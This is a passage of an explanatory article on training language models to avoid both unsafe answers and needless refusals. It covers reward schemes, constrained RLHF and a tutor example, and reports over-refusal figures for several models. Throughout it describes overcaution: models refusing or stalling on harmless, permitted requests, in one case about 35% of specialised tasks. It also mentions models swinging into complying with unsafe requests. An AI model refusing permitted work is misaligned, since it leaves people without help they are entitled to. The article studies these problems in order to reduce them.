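| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR did best on every measure, and also beat an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, which had a combined score of 0.909. But the quadratic mean used for the combined score is an odd choice for detecting refusal, because it gives unbalanced rates an even higher score than the ordinary average does. A model that refused everything would score 0.71. SEAR's score is high enough that neither of its two rates can be below 85%, so it can't be refusing everything.

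The improvement over the baselines is modest. Kim and Kumar trained each version four times and averaged the weights into one model, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is noise. The baseline with only the answer reward also did fairly well, which suggests that training on harmless prompts is mostly what prevents collapse.

Other recent methods also score harmless prompts separately. For these prompts, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a score of 1 to a fully helpful response and 0 to a complete refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) also rewards the model for recognising in its reasoning that the prompt is harmless and for answering consistently with that.

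*AUDITPLAN* (2026) instead makes a safe answer's reward depend on whether the model identified the threat correctly. In the main part of its reward, a safe answer earns +2 with a correct plan but −0.5 with a wrong one, so refusing blindly loses points. But an unsafe answer with a wrong plan earns 0, which is more than a safe answer earns with the same plan. The reward's other terms, including one for safety, have to correct this.

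Developers who penalise over-refusal still have to choose how to weight it against safety. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes early experiments in which safety and over-refusal had roughly equal weights. The model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones, so the final version gives safety a much larger weight.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Developers can also choose how much harm to allow and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they called the cost. They then maximised average helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost. For a tutor, the equivalent would be

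maximise gain, subject to leak rate ≤ L.

Training alternates between two steps. The model learns from the reward gain − λ × leak rate, and then λ changes according to

new λ = old λ + step size × (leak rate − L), but never below 0.

The penalty grows while the tutor's leak rate is above the limit and shrinks once the rate falls below it. The tutor can then concentrate on teaching.

Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, in three rounds. Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts, and human raters also found the final model much more helpful, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. They also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The model was less helpful at high weights and less safe at low ones, and even the best fixed weights did worse than the adjustable weight, λ. The gaps between the seven values may partly explain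 this, since a fixed weight equal to the value λ settles on should favour much the same behaviour.

A limit doesn't prevent refusal if the model can't meet it by helping. If the tutor can mix the three kinds of behaviour at random, these are the best mixtures:

| Leak limit | Best mixture | Gain | λ that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ⅞ scaffolding, ⅛ telling | 26.4 points | about 0.14 |
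| 10% | All scaffolding | 25 points | 0.14 to 2.5 |
| 5% | Half scaffolding, half refusing | 12.5 points | 2.5 |
| 0% | All refusing | 0 points | 2.5 or more |

Setting the limit on the leak rate to zero brings refusal back. The leak rate can't go below zero, so λ can rise but never fall. With a step size of 1, a scaffolding tutor that leaks in 10% of dialogues raises λ by 0.1 per update. If λ starts at 1, it passes 2.5 after 16 updates, and refusing then earns more reward than scaffolding.

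A tutor that could teach without any leaks would avoid this, but only if the judge made no mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good dialogues, even a perfect tutor has a measured leak rate of 2%, and if the limit is lower, λ keeps rising until the tutor says less or refuses. The limit therefore has to be above the judge's false-alarm rate on good teaching.

Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit as a condition on every possible response, but that was too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead. With an average, many very safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones, and refusals are an easy source of very safe responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses this by constraining the whole distribution of costs. This controls rare, severe harms better, but it doesn't require the model to help.

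Limiting refusals is a more direct solution. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires a high probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a low probability of refusing each safe one, so a model that always refuses violates the second requirement. But the paper's method identifies refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", so it misses many of them.

Developers can also reverse the problem and set a minimum for helpfulness. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires its model to achieve 70% of the available improvement in helpfulness over a starting policy. A tutor that had to produce an average gain of at least 20 points couldn't refuse everyone, but it could still refuse one student in five, because scaffolding for the other four would bring the average to exactly 20.

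### Do developers report both kinds of error?

OpenAI and Anthropic now often report needless refusals as well as unsafe responses. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did but also refused more harmless ones.

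A model with a low over-refusal rate can also have new safety problems. Anthropic found very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but some of their responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. For the hardest everyday prompts, the main measure in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card is the share of responses without disallowed content, so it doesn't measure needless refusals.

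Even a good pair of scores for the model can miss refusals caused by the software around it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, separate safeguards redirected some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long, specialised tasks in their test, often because the safeguards mistook science questions for risky biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards for Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless uses, but they still trigger more readily than those for Opus 5.
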